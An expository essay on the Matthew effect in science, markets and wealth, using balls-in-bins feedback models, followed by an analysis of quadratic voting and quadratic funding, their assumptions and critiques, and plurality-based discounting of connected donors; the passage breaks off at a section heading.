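# Can the design of collective funding and voting offset the Matthew effect in winner-take-most markets?

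## How wealth and attention compound

In many markets, a few participants receive most of the income or attention. Economists call these winner-take-most markets. A handful of performers draw most of the listening, one or two messaging services hold most of the users, and a small part of the population owns a large part of the wealth. The gap between those at the top and everyone else comes partly from skill and effort and partly from the Matthew effect, the tendency of those already ahead to gain more because they are ahead, whatever their merit.

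Some economists and engineers think that better rules for dividing a community's shared money among projects, or for counting its votes, could counteract this tendency. They mainly have in mind quadratic funding and quadratic voting, which give many people with a little each more weight against one person with a lot. Much of the money pays for public goods, such as street lighting and free software, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which a supplier cannot easily exclude anyone. Because people can enjoy these goods without paying, markets tend to supply too little of them, and communities collect money for them in other ways. The projects that seek this money still compete for donors' attention, and that competition can become as lopsided as the one between singers.

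### Credit in science

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly observed that famous scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. A physicist among them said that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people". Merton named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more, and those who have not lose even the little they had.

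The laureates saw the better-known scientist get the credit for joint papers, because readers remember the name they know, and for discoveries that two people made independently. Merton also recounts that a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he was the author. This evidence is suggestive at best. Merton thought the laureates credible because they were describing an injustice that favoured them, but conceded that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behaved like Rayleigh's committee.

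Some laureates tried to correct the imbalance by putting a junior colleague's name first, but this did little good because readers still looked for a famous name. One laureate told Zuckerman that readers would give the laureate credit for all of the work wherever the name appeared.

A fixed number of places at the top makes inequality worse. The French Academy has forty seats, and Merton lists Descartes, Molière and Rousseau among those who never got one. Some of these omissions were errors of judgment, but most happened because there were only forty seats. A prize with few winners turns a small difference in merit, or none, into a large difference in standing, which the Matthew effect can then widen.

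### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how unequally something is divided among people. Suppose five people hold $50, $20, $15, $10 and $5, for a total of $100. The simplest measure of concentration is the share held by the largest holders. Here the top person has 50% and the top two have 70%.

The Gini coefficient takes in everybody. Add up the gaps between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times the total:

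G = (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all pairs) / (n × sum of x_i)

The five people form ten pairs, and the gaps within these pairs add up to 200 dollars. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives a Gini of 0.40. The Gini would be 0 if everyone held the same amount and 0.80 if one person held all 100 dollars. This maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

One measure can change while the other stays the same. If the top person keeps 50 dollars and the other four have 12.50 each, the top share is still 50% but the Gini falls to 0.30. If five newcomers with nothing join the original group, the top share stays at 50% while the Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Anyone who reports that a rule has lowered concentration therefore has to specify the measure and which people it includes.

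*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) cites a Gini coefficient of 0.85 for wealth in the United States and 0.67 for earnings. The richest 0.1% of Americans hold about 20% of the country's net worth.

### Cheap copies and stars

A singer in a theatre can sing to only so many people, so before recording there was work for singers of every level of talent. Once recordings cost almost nothing to copy, every listener can hear the best singer. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), Sherwin Rosen theorized that markets like this turn small differences in talent into very large differences in income.

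In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), the economist Moshe Adler, who has long held a rival view, argues that Rosen's result applies in fewer cases than it seems to. If several singers share the top level of talent, competition forces the winner to charge no more than average cost, so the star is poor. If one singer is far better than the rest, that singer is a monopolist and may well prefer a high price and a small audience. A star becomes both very popular and very rich only with an intermediate lead in talent.

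Adler adds an example, adapted from Lex Borghans and Loek Groot (1998). Two listeners would each pay $1 to hear artist A and $2 to hear the better artist B. Without copying, each artist serves one listener at those prices. If copying is free and B asks both listeners for $1.50, A can win them both by offering copies at 25 cents, since each listener then comes out 75 cents ahead with A and only 50 cents ahead with B. Competition therefore holds B to $1 a copy, and two copies bring in the same $2 that B earned from one listener before. In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) argues that superstar incomes can also arise in markets without cheap copying, and that small differences in quality need not produce large differences in earnings. Cheap copying thus removes the limit on how many people one seller can serve, but does not by itself explain why the money stays with that seller.

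Adler's own explanation, first published in 1985, starts from the fact that people enjoy an artist more when they know more about the artist's work. They learn by listening, by talking with friends and by reading the press, and the last two are easier when the artist is popular. Each consumer therefore has a reason to prefer whoever other consumers prefer. Suppose many artists are equally good and newcomers to the market pick one at random. By chance one artist gets slightly ahead, others switch to that artist so they can talk about the same person, and the lead grows. Artists can also buy an early lead. Authors buy copies of their own books to reach the bestseller list, and musicians have paid disc jockeys for airtime.

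If Rosen is right, an equally talented rival can take the market by charging a little less. Adler's account rules this out, because a lower price does not make up for having nobody to discuss the music with. Listeners are also likely to conclude that the less popular artist is worse, since they are comparing unfamiliar work with familiar work. Yet Adler does not want concentration to vanish. If every listener followed a different artist, there would be no common culture, so spreading attention more evenly has a drawback for the audience.

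Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), were more worried about the contestants. They argued that big prizes draw too many people into careers where nearly all will lose, and that some neglect an education that would have earned them a decent living elsewhere. They also argued that people can remember only so many names, so competitors fight ever harder to be one of them. Rosen was sceptical about the harm and thought that hopefuls quickly learn their odds and leave.

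### Networks and lock-in

Some products gain value directly from having more users. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Other products improve with use because their makers learn from experience. Both are examples of what economists call increasing returns to adoption.

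Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how such a market can settle by accident on one technology, which may not be the best. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already worked through the mechanism. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, in equal numbers. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers technology B, but each earlier adopter makes a technology more attractive to both. Suppose, for example, that buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has bought either, that the other buyers do the reverse, and that each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology chosen. While the two technologies are close, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead changes like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead,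 its extra users add more than 2 points to its value, so even buyers who prefer A choose B, and A gets no new adopters. One technology will eventually gain a lead of that size, usually within several hundred purchases, but no one can predict which.

Arthur argues that once a market has locked in, a small subsidy to the loser changes nothing, because the gap in value is already too wide and grows with every sale. A subsidy large enough to matter may instead drive out the former winner, so a government that wants to keep both in the market has a very narrow range of subsidies to choose from.

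Not every technology has increasing returns, and those returns may not last. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads because developers use the good dam sites first, so Arthur expects power-generation technologies to share their market. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience eventually run out.

### Visibility

Attention compounds even when readers gain nothing from choosing what others choose. Merton described how scientists face far more papers than they can read. Surveys of the time found that an individual chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers who must skip nearly everything use an author's reputation to decide what to read. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the authors' identity accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices. Readers also read a paper by a known author more carefully and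 so get more out of it, which further raises the author's reputation.

Merton also reports visibility scores for physicists, which the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole had compiled. Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, holders of lesser awards 38, and physicists without awards 17. On their own these figures fit a world of pure merit just as well. More telling is the Coles' finding that physicists who already did good work became more visible after they won a more prestigious award. (Experiments that give the same work different starting popularity separate luck from merit more cleanly.)

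Merton also saw a use for the Matthew effect, since a famous name draws readers to a paper. A laureate who leaves their name off a student's paper protects the student's credit, but then perhaps nobody reads the paper. The effect reaches institutions as well. Six American universities awarded 22% of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but trained 69% of the doctorate holders who went on to win a Nobel prize. Good students go where the prestige and money are, which Merton thought made it very hard to build a new centre of excellence elsewhere.

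### Returns that rise with wealth

Larger fortunes can grow at a faster rate. If everyone earned the same return, wealth would grow but each person's share of it would not change. Fagereng and colleagues tested whether returns rise with wealth, using tax records for all of Norway, where a wealth tax requires people to report what they own and banks supply most of the figures. Between 2005 and 2015, people at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th. After tax, the difference was 10 points.

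Debt accounts for much of that gap. People who owe more than they own have a negative average return because of the interest they pay. But among people with positive net worth, the return still rises steadily with wealth, and faster at the very top.

Only part of this is a Matthew effect. A rich person may earn higher returns because they are rich, for instance by getting access to better investments, which economists call "scale dependence". Or they may earn higher returns because they invest well, which is also how they became rich. Economists call this "type dependence". Fagereng and colleagues find both. Observable traits, including past wealth and exposure to risk, explain about a third of the variation in returns, and adding lasting differences between individuals raises this to a half. These differences appear even in insured deposit accounts, where appetite for risk should not matter.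 Both kinds of dependence concentrate wealth, but a rule meant to offset only unearned advantage should target only scale dependence.

A small difference in returns can greatly widen a wealth gap over time. If one person has $1 million earning 5% a year and another has $100,000 earning 2%, and neither adds nor withdraws money, the ratio between their wealth grows from 10 to 1 to about 24 to 1 after thirty years.

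### The feedback exponent

All these routes share a structure: what a participant has now affects what it gets next. Mathematicians study this with balls and bins. The bins are the participants, and each ball is a unit of whatever they compete for, be it a dollar, a user or a citation. Units arrive one at a time, and the next one goes to participant i with probability

P_i = x_i^g / (x_1^g + x_2^g + … + x_n^g)

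where x_i is what participant i already has and g is the feedback exponent. At g = 0 present holdings make no difference and everyone has the same chance. The larger g is, the more a lead counts.

Whether a lead grows depends on a single comparison. If the leader's chance of getting the next unit is higher than its present share, the share tends to rise, and if it is lower the share tends to fall. Take two participants who split the market 60/40:

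| Feedback exponent | Calculation | Leader's chance of the next unit | Tendency of the 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | √60 / (√60 + √40) | 55% | falls |
| 1 | 60 / (60 + 40) | 60% | stays, on average |
| 2 | 60² / (60² + 40²) | 69% | rises |

The investors above fit the same scheme, with an effective exponent of about 1.4. The richer one holds 10 times as much as the poorer one but gains 25 times as much in the first year ($50,000 against $2,000), and 10 to the power 1.4 is about 25. Such a number is only a rough guide, because no single exponent describes Arthur's buyers, who ignore a small lead but all follow a large one.

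When the exponent equals 1, the process is Pólya's urn. You draw a ball at random from an urn of red and green balls, put it back, and add another of the same colour. With 60 red balls and 40 green, the expected share of red after the next draw is (60 + 0.6) / 101, which is still 60%. Each colour's expected share after a draw always equals its current share. Actual shares do change, mostly at the start, when a single ball is a large part of the total. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher recall in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* that if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. So in one case out of five, one colour ends with 90% or more, even though neither started with an advantage.

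Even when many participants start out identical, luck of this kind produces considerable inequality. In *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem*, Chung, Handjani and Jungreis (2003) derive that when there are many bins, the chance that a given bin ends with at least x times the average is roughly e^−x. Such a distribution has a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, and its top tenth holds about a third of the total.

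When the exponent is above 1, one participant ends up with nearly everything. Drinea and colleagues start two bins with one ball each at exponent 2 and stop at 1,000 balls. With a probability of 0.864, one of the bins then holds five balls or fewer. When the bins instead start with 100 and 200 balls, the smaller one gains only about another hundred on average, however long the process runs. It averages about 197 balls when the system holds 10,000 and 201 when it holds a million. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, starts from the stronger theorem that after some finite time one bin receives every new ball.

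When the exponent g is only slightly above 1, a market can look open for years and still be on its way to a monopoly. At g = 1.1, Drinea and colleagues find a chance of more than 20% that neither of two bins holds over 80% of the balls after a million have been added. In Oliveira's result, the probability that no clear leader has emerged after n balls shrinks like n to the power 1 − g, so at 1.1 it takes about a thousand times as many balls to halve that probability. Once a bin leads, however, it tends to stay ahead. If it starts with 52% of a large number of balls, its share will very probably never drop to 51%.

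**When the exponent is below 1**, shares eventually even out, whatever the starting point. Chung and colleagues prove this for any fixed number of participants. But it can take a long time. In an approximation by Drinea and colleagues that ignores chance, a 60/40 split of 100 units at exponent 0.5 narrows to 55/45 when the total reaches about 400. At exponent 0.9, the same change takes more than 100,000 units. As a rule of thumb, halving a modest lead in shares requires the total to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/(1 − g), where g is the exponent.

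Meanwhile, the lead in units grows. At 400 units, the 55/45 split is a gap of 40, up from 20 at the beginning. The same participant can also stay in first place. According to *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, for exponents between 1/2 and 1 there is no monopoly, but one bin almost surely takes the lead at some point and keeps it permanently.

Free entry alone is a weak remedy, and it does not prevent dominance when the exponent is above 1. Chung and colleagues let each arriving ball open a new bin with some fixed probability. At exponent 2, a single bin still dominates, and only finitely many of the bins that ever enter reach three balls. At exponent 1, open entry produces a power law, with many tiny bins and a few enormous ones. Below 1, large bins become exponentially rare, provided certain limits exist.

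### What a counteracting rule has to do

One way to offset the Matthew effect is to bring the exponent of the whole process below 1, not just that of the funding or voting rule, which usually handles only part of what participants receive. Suppose the market distributes some new units at exponent 2 and a corrective rule distributes the rest at 0.5. When the leader holds 60% and its rival 40%, the leader's chance of getting a new unit is 69% through the market and 55% through the rule. To stop the lead from growing, the combined chance must fall to 60%, which requires about 65% of all new units to pass through the rule. Even a rule that split its units equally, regardless of popularity, would have to handle 48%.

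A smaller correction may still prevent a monopoly, even if it doesn't equalise shares. In this example, if half of the new units go through the rule, the leader's share still rises from 60% but levels off at around 81%. Under the market alone, it would have risen to nearly 100%.

A rule that favours the underdog at every step can still leave some competitors permanently behind. Sorkin, in *The Power of Choice in a Generalized Polya Urn Model*, studies a process that draws several urns according to their popularity and then gives the new ball to the emptiest of them. When the exponent on popularity is below 1, the urns even out, as they would without the preference for the emptiest. When it is above 1, they may even out, but there is also a positive chance that some urns stop growing forever. The preference for the emptiest doesn't help an urn that is too unpopular to be drawn.

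The alternative is to leave the exponent unchanged and transfer enough from the leaders to offset the growth in their share. With an exponent of 2, a 60/40 split of 100 units and total growth of 5% a year, the leader receives about 3.46 of the 5 new units, while 3 would keep its share constant. Moving 0.46 units a year from the leader to the other participant, a little under 1% of the leader's holdings, keeps the split at 60/40, and a larger transfer narrows it. Models of random wealth exchange have a similar threshold. The transfer has to continue for as long as the exponent stays above 1. Even when Drinea and colleagues start two bins with 1,000 balls each and an exponent of 2, the distribution is already tending clearly toward monopoly by the time the system holds a million balls.

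## The case for quadratic funding and quadratic voting

Quadratic voting and quadratic funding weaken the link between money and influence by taking the square root of what each person puts in. The main people behind them are the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, the law professor Eric Posner, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. They argue that markets give weight only to money and that one-person-one-vote ignores how much people care, so they wanted something in between.

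Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, illustrate the trouble with majority votes by imagining a town that votes on whether to build a park. The park would be worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, and the other 11,000 would each lose $2. The majority votes it down, although the park would have made the town $978,000 better off overall.

Selling votes at a fixed price makes things worse. Suppose a vote costs $1 and raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. Each vote is worth $10 to someone who would gain $1,000 from a project, so they buy many. A vote is worth only 50 cents to someone who would lose $50, so they buy none. If more than twenty people would each lose $50, the project does more harm than good, but it still wins because only its one supporter buys votes.

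Voluntary donations have a similar flaw, as Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) explain in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. A selfish person gives to a public good only until the next dollar brings them just a dollar's worth of benefit. If a thousand people benefit equally, giving stops when another dollar would still do $1,000 worth of good. If some people care more than others, the amount depends only on the wishes of the person who cares most.

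### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting (QV), casting v votes costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100. A voter who spends 100 times as many credits as another therefore gets only 10 times as many votes.

The price rises this way so that votes reflect how much people care. Each extra vote costs about twice the number already bought, so the fourth costs 7 credits, the eighth 15 and the sixteenth 31. People buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. The vote total therefore measures the combined strength of everyone's preferences.

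Posner and Weyl give an example with three groups of ten people. A project would bring each member of the first group $1,600, cost each member of the second $800 and cost each member of the third $400. Everyone thinks one more vote has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the outcome, so a vote is worth $16, $8 or $4 to them, depending on their group. Members of the three groups buy 8, 4 and 2 votes each, and the project passes by 80 votes to 60. A majority vote would have rejected it by 20 to 10, losing a net gain of $4,000. Each voter pays $64, $16 or $4, and the organisers return the money in equal shares of $28, so the people who cared least get back more than they spent.

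This version uses real money, but Posner and Weyl don't think the rich would win every vote. To outvote 1,000 poor people who spend $1 each, a rich person would have to spend more than $1 million, and that money would go back to the other voters. The rich also couldn't vote themselves a transfer. Suppose a law took $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gave $50 to everyone in the top 1%. No winner would spend more than $49 on it, which buys seven votes. The losers could defeat it by buying half a vote each for 25 cents. Posner and Weyl add that rich people often disagree with one another.

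The million-dollar figure, however, applies to a rich person acting alone. A hundred rich people who want the same thing can match the 1,000 votes by buying ten each, for $10,000 in total. Posner and Weyl themselves cite research that found that the wealthiest Americans tend to take the same side.

Another version uses credits instead of money. The organisers give every voter the same number of credits, which can be used only to vote on a list of issues. Wealthier voters then have no direct advantage, and voters show how much they care about one issue by giving up votes on the others.

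### Numbers against willingness to pay

The square is one choice among many. Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, worked out what other prices would do in a society so large that each person has only a tiny chance of changing the result. If v votes cost v to the power κ, where κ is greater than 1, the winner is almost always the side with the larger total of

(each supporter's willingness to pay)^ρ, where ρ = 1/(κ − 1)

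Under the quadratic rule κ is 2, so ρ is 1 and the rule adds up what people would pay. As κ rises and the price gets steeper, ρ falls towards 0, where every supporter counts the same, as in a majority vote. As κ falls towards 1, ρ grows without limit and the person willing to pay the most decides.

In one of their examples, a quarter of the population would pay 10 to get its way and the other three quarters would pay 1. Another compares American households with incomes of $142,000 and $28,000, the 80th and 20th percentiles in 2019, assuming that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. Eguia and Xefteris calculate the income effect for the second and fourth powers, and the other rows apply the same formula.

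| Cost of v votes | ρ | Winner in the first example | Influence of the richer household relative to the poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 2 | the quarter | 26 times |
| v² | 1 | the quarter | 5 times |
| v³ | 1/2 | the quarter, narrowly | 2.3 times |
| v⁴ | 1/3 | the three quarters | 1.7 times |
| one person, one vote | 0 | the three quarters | equal |

When people pay with money, the quadratic rule doesn't remove the advantage of wealth. Votes grow only with the square root of spending, but richer people spend enough more that their influence still rises in proportion to what they are willing to pay. A household with five times the income spends about 25 times as much and gets five times the votes.

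A designer who mainly wants to reduce the influence of money could use the fourth power. But willingness to pay depends on both wealth and how much people care, so this would also reduce the influence of people who care more. If the quarter in the first example would pay more because the decision affects them ten times as much, overruling them repeats the mistake about the park. Eguia and Xefteris mention that organisers could in theory charge richer people more for the same votes. But organisers would then need to know what everyone owns, and giving everyone equal credits is much simpler.

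### Quadratic funding

Quadratic voting requires a list of options that somebody has drawn up beforehand. Buterin and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to propose a project at any time, so they applied the same idea to donations. Under quadratic funding (QF), people give to the projects they like, and a sponsor adds enough to bring each project's total funding F up to

F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

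where c_i is the gift of donor i. The match is F minus the gifts themselves.

If one donor gives $10,000, the square root is 100, and squaring that gives $10,000, so the sponsor adds nothing. If 100 donors give $10 each, the square roots are about 3.16 each and add up to about 316, and the square of that sum is $100,000. The donors gave $1,000, so the sponsor owes the other $99,000. The second project gets ten times as much funding as the first, with a tenth of the donations.

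*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) rewrites the match as a sum over pairs of donors, with donors i and j adding 2√(c_i × c_j). The 100 donors form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $20. A project with only one donor has no pairs, so it gets no match. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, and so does the match when gifts are equal.

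*Plural Funding*, a short statement from RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes the rule, says the aim is to direct public money to projects that benefit many people instead of those with a few wealthy backers. The formula strongly favours small gifts. If another person gives $10 to the project with 100 donors, its claim on the sponsor's money rises by $2,000, or $200 for each dollar given. If the $10,000 donor gives that amount to it instead, the claim rises by about $63,000, or $6 for each dollar. But the rich donor still directs over thirty times as much of the sponsor's money as the small one.

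### Why the benefits add up to one

The main argument for QF is a theorem that Buterin and colleagues prove in a few steps. Under certain assumptions, QF gives every project the amount of money that is best for the group as a whole. Let V_i(F) be the value in dollars that person i gets from a project with funding F, and let V_i′(F) be the value to that person of one more dollar of funding. The best amount is the one at which V_i′(F), added up over everyone, equals $1. With less funding, another dollar would bring the group more than $1 of benefit, and with more funding it would bring less.

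1. Donor i chooses the gift c_i that makes V_i(F) − c_i as large as possible.
2. When donor i gives one more dollar, the project's funding rises by (sum of √c_j) / √c_i dollars. This is the derivative of the QF formula.
3. The donor stops when this extra funding is worth exactly $1 to them, so V_i′(F) × (sum of √c_j) / √c_i = 1.
4. Rearranged, the donor's marginal benefit is V_i′(F) = √c_i / (sum of √c_j).
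5. Each donor's marginal benefit is therefore a fraction of the same total, and over all donors these fractions add up to 1, which is the condition for the best amount.

The match makes up for the benefits to other people that a selfish donor ignores. If the square root of a donor's contribution is a tenth of the sum of all donors' square roots, each extra dollar they give adds $10 of funding, so they give until an extra dollar of funding is worth only 10 cents to them.

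Suppose ten neighbours each value street lighting at 20 times the square root of the dollars spent on it. Without a match, they stop giving at $100 in total, because another dollar of spending would be worth only $1 to each of them, even though it would be worth $10 to all ten together. Under QF, each gives $100 and the sponsor adds $9,000, so $10,000 is spent on lighting. Another dollar would then be worth 10 cents to each neighbour and $1 to all ten together. Their total benefit minus the full cost, including the sponsor's part, is $10,000, compared with $1,900 without the match.

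Buterin and colleagues also considered replacing the square root and the square with other powers. An outer power of 1 gives plain donations. If it is between 1 and 2, projects with many small beneficiaries get too little funding. If it is above 2, public goods get too much.

### When the matching pool is fixed

Since no sponsor has unlimited money, Buterin and colleagues suggest that a sponsor pay every project the same fraction of its claim, chosen to use up the matching pool. Suppose three projects share a pool of $37,000:

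| Project | Gifts | Full claim | Match paid | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 × $10 | $99,000 | $24,750 | $25,750 |
| B | 50 × $20 | $49,000 | $12,250 | $13,250 |
| C | 1 × $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The claims add up to $148,000, so the sponsor pays a quarter of each. Donors who know this give less than the ideal amount. When a project has many donors, they stop at the point where another dollar of funding would still do about $4 worth of good. Every such project falls short by roughly the same factor, so Buterin and colleagues consider the division of the pool close to the best available. Pasquini (2020) finds this approximation less exact than they suggest, with a larger error when the pool is small compared with the claims.

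Matching pools are usually too small to cover the claims on them. Pasquini studied two 2020 rounds on Gitcoin, a website that uses QF to fund open-source software. The rounds lasted 19 and 16 days, but in the main categories claims exceeded the pool in less than four. After that, projects were competing for a fixed sum, and with each new claim, every project received a smaller fraction of what it had claimed.

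Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proposes to divide only the pool and to keep the donors' own money for the next round. When the full amounts exceed the pool, project p then receives

D × F_p / (sum of F over all projects)

where D is the pool and F_p is the full amount under the QF formula. Pasquini argues that this makes another dollar equally valuable in every project, but the proof fails. It requires the marginal benefit of every funded project to exceed the weighted average of them all by the same positive amount, and they cannot all be above their own average. The formula is still a simple way to split a pool, but it doesn't have the guarantee that the unlimited version has.

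### What the theorem assumes

Quadratic funding rests on several assumptions besides unlimited matching money. If taxes provide the money, donors must ignore what their gifts will add to their own tax bills. Organisers must be able to verify that each donor is a different person, because someone with many accounts could form pairs with themselves. Donors must also be selfish and act independently, since friends who agree to support one another's projects could create large claims on the matching money. Buterin and colleagues admit that without some control over fraud the system "simply cannot get off the ground", and call collusion perhaps its greatest challenge.

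They also assume that the benefit of extra funding shrinks smoothly as a project grows. But a bridge may be useless until it is complete, so nobody wants to give unless others do too. For such projects, they suggest letting people withdraw their gifts until the project reaches its funding threshold.

The proof also assumes that donors know one another's preferences. Buterin and colleagues think their results don't depend heavily on this, but Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, find that they do. How much a gift achieves depends on what everyone else gives, so donors who know only their own preferences have to guess. QF then reaches the best amount only under very special conditions, and the loss can grow with the number of people. The ten neighbours are an exception because, given how they value lighting, each does best by giving $100 whatever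 the others give. With a slightly different formula for the benefit, each neighbour's best gift would depend on the others' gifts.

### Value and equality

Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly in some other way, for instance by giving everyone the same to start with. This is the assumption that matters most for concentration. They write that they are interested in "maximization of dollar-equivalent value" and not in dividing that value fairly, and they add in their conclusion that they "do not even touch distributive issues". Small gifts get a large match because free riding is worst when many people each benefit a little, and any gain in equality is a side effect.

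In an unequal society, the side effect can be reversed. Suppose ten richer neighbours on a second street need light just as much as the first ten, but would pay three times as much for the same lighting because money means less to them. Each gives $900, and the street ends up with $90,000, of which the sponsor pays $81,000. The poorer street gets $9,000 from the same sponsor. Both amounts are exactly right by the theorem's standard, which measures benefit by what people would pay. QF could therefore work perfectly and still send nine times as much public money to the richer street.

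The rule can also make funding more unequal among projects. It reduced inequality in the table above because project C's lead rested on a single large gift. C received 83% of the donations but only 20% of the total funding, and the largest share of the total was project A's 53%. But suppose that one project has 100 donors and its only rival has 50, all giving $10. The first project has two thirds of the donations, but its claim on the matching fund is $99,000 against $24,500, so it gets 80% of the match. When gifts are equal, funding rises with the square of the number of donors. If a project also attracts donors in proportion to the funding it already has, the match works like a feedback exponent of 2, and that kind of process ends with one participant holding nearly everything.

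QF thus reduces a lead that comes from a few large gifts and widens one that comes from many supporters. Its inventors, Buterin and colleagues, consider the second effect an advantage because it discourages people from spreading their money over many small projects that do the same thing. If a community splits into two equal halves with separate projects, each half gets a quarter of the original funding, so the two together get half. A project that serves twice as many people may well deserve more than twice the money that donors would give it without a match. But the formula counts supporters the same whether they came because a project is useful to them or because it was already famous.

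### An objection from philanthropy

Luis Freitas, one of the economists who studied the information problem, wrote a broader critique, *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money. Freitas argues that QF suits few of the uses philanthropists have in mind. It does little to raise money, because the sponsor has to supply most of it. With ten equal donors, 90% of a project's funding comes from the match. In return, the sponsor gets information about how to spend money it already has.

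Even this information may be misleading, because the theorem assumes selfish people who pay for things they will use themselves, while charitable donors and expert grantmakers are trying to help others. Suppose 100 donors abroad would each pay $500 for the same village well. Under the theorem, their concern counts as $50,000 of benefit, even if the well is worth only $500 to the villagers. Agreement among several experts may be a good reason to increase a grant, but Freitas sees no reason to increase it in proportion to the square of their number. A commenter on the post adds that well-meaning people are often wrong about what would help, and that adding up their preferences doesn't correct their mistakes.

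Another commenter says the prediction-market company Manifold used QF to distribute charitable donations in 2022 and gave it up after one round, because it didn't seem to encourage people to give more or to divide the money particularly well. One company's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that QF isn't a good tool for fundraising.

Supporters can answer some of this. Sponsors could give each expert money to keep or to donate with a quadratic match, so that experts would give up their own money when they back a project. Longer rounds with visible running totals would let donors respond to one another instead of guessing. Several commenters also thought that Freitas's standard was too strict, since a rule can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than no coordination at all. Freitas agreed that it can, but replied that the theorem was the main reason to expect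 QF to do better than an ordinary one-to-one match.

Someone who wants QF mainly as a counterweight to rich donors doesn't need the theorem. Whatever the donors' motives, one gift of $10,000 draws no match, while a hundred gifts of $10 create a large claim on matching funds. But without the theorem, they have no special reason to use a square. New York City, for example, has matched small contributions to local election campaigns six to one, up to a limit of $175. Under that rule, the hundred gifts of $10 would draw $6,000. Buterin and colleagues object that sponsors set such ratios and limits largely arbitrarily. If donors don't behave as the theorem assumes, the exponent in QF is open to the same objection.

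## The case for discounting support from connected people

Quadratic funding gives a project a larger match for having more donors, on the assumption that each donor decides alone. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf*, an explainer for the site's users, describes a company that tells four of its employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. Quadratic funding rewards their agreement as if they had reached it independently. Checking identities wouldn't help, because the donors really are four different people.

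Weyl, one of QF's inventors, now thinks the rule should account for such ties. So do the computer scientist Joel Miller, Miller's co-author Leon Erichsen, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They want support from people who already act together to count for less, and agreement between people from different groups to count for more. They call this principle plurality.

In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that catching cheats isn't enough, because the formula responds the same way to a conspiracy and an ordinary friendship. Their 2022 paper, *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, says that under a better rule the match would grow more and more slowly as one person gives more, as a coordinated group gives more, and as a group adds members. Quadratic funding meets only the first of these three conditions.

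### When donors care about each other

The theorem behind QF works because selfish donors stop giving when the value of another dollar of funding, added up over all of them, is exactly $1. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, change one assumption. Their donors also care about what other people get out of a project, so donor i tries to increase

û_i(F) = sum over all j of α_ij × u_j(F)

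where u_j(F) is the benefit to person j of funding F, and α_ij is how much donor i cares about that benefit. Everyone gives their own benefit a weight of 1.

The total is still $1, but it now includes some benefits more than once. A benefit to person j counts when j decides what to give, and again when j's friends decide. Without the repeats, the benefits of another dollar add up to less than $1, so the project already has too much money. This result, their Theorem 1, holds whenever at least one person cares at all about another who benefits.

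The damage can be large. Suppose the ten neighbours who wanted street lighting each care a tenth as much about every other neighbour's benefit as about their own. Each gives $361 instead of $100, and the sponsor adds $32,490. Total spending on lighting reaches $36,100, although the best amount is still $10,000. Total benefit minus cost falls from $10,000 to $1,900, the same as selfish neighbours achieved without a match. These kinder neighbours would have reached $3,439 without one.

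When the matching pool is fixed, overfunding one project takes money from the others. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two people benefit from project 1, and a third benefits equally from project 2. Everybody else gets nothing from either project but cares about the third person. Project 1 does more good, so it should get more money. But suppose there are nine of these well-wishers and everyone gives $10. Project 2 then has ten donors and a claim of $900 on the pool, while project 1 has two donors and a claim of $20. Project 2 gets 98% of the match, and with enough well-wishers it would get almost the whole pool.

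This argument depends on what counts as a benefit. Miller and colleagues leave out the well-wishers' satisfaction to avoid counting the third person's benefit many times. Someone who thinks this satisfaction matters in itself would see less waste. Their choice seems reasonable for public money, though, since a project's value to its users doesn't rise when more strangers hear about it. In their model, advertising works the same way as friendship, by making people care about a project they don't use. A team that wants a bigger match may find it easier to advertise than to improve its work.

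### Discounting pairs of donors

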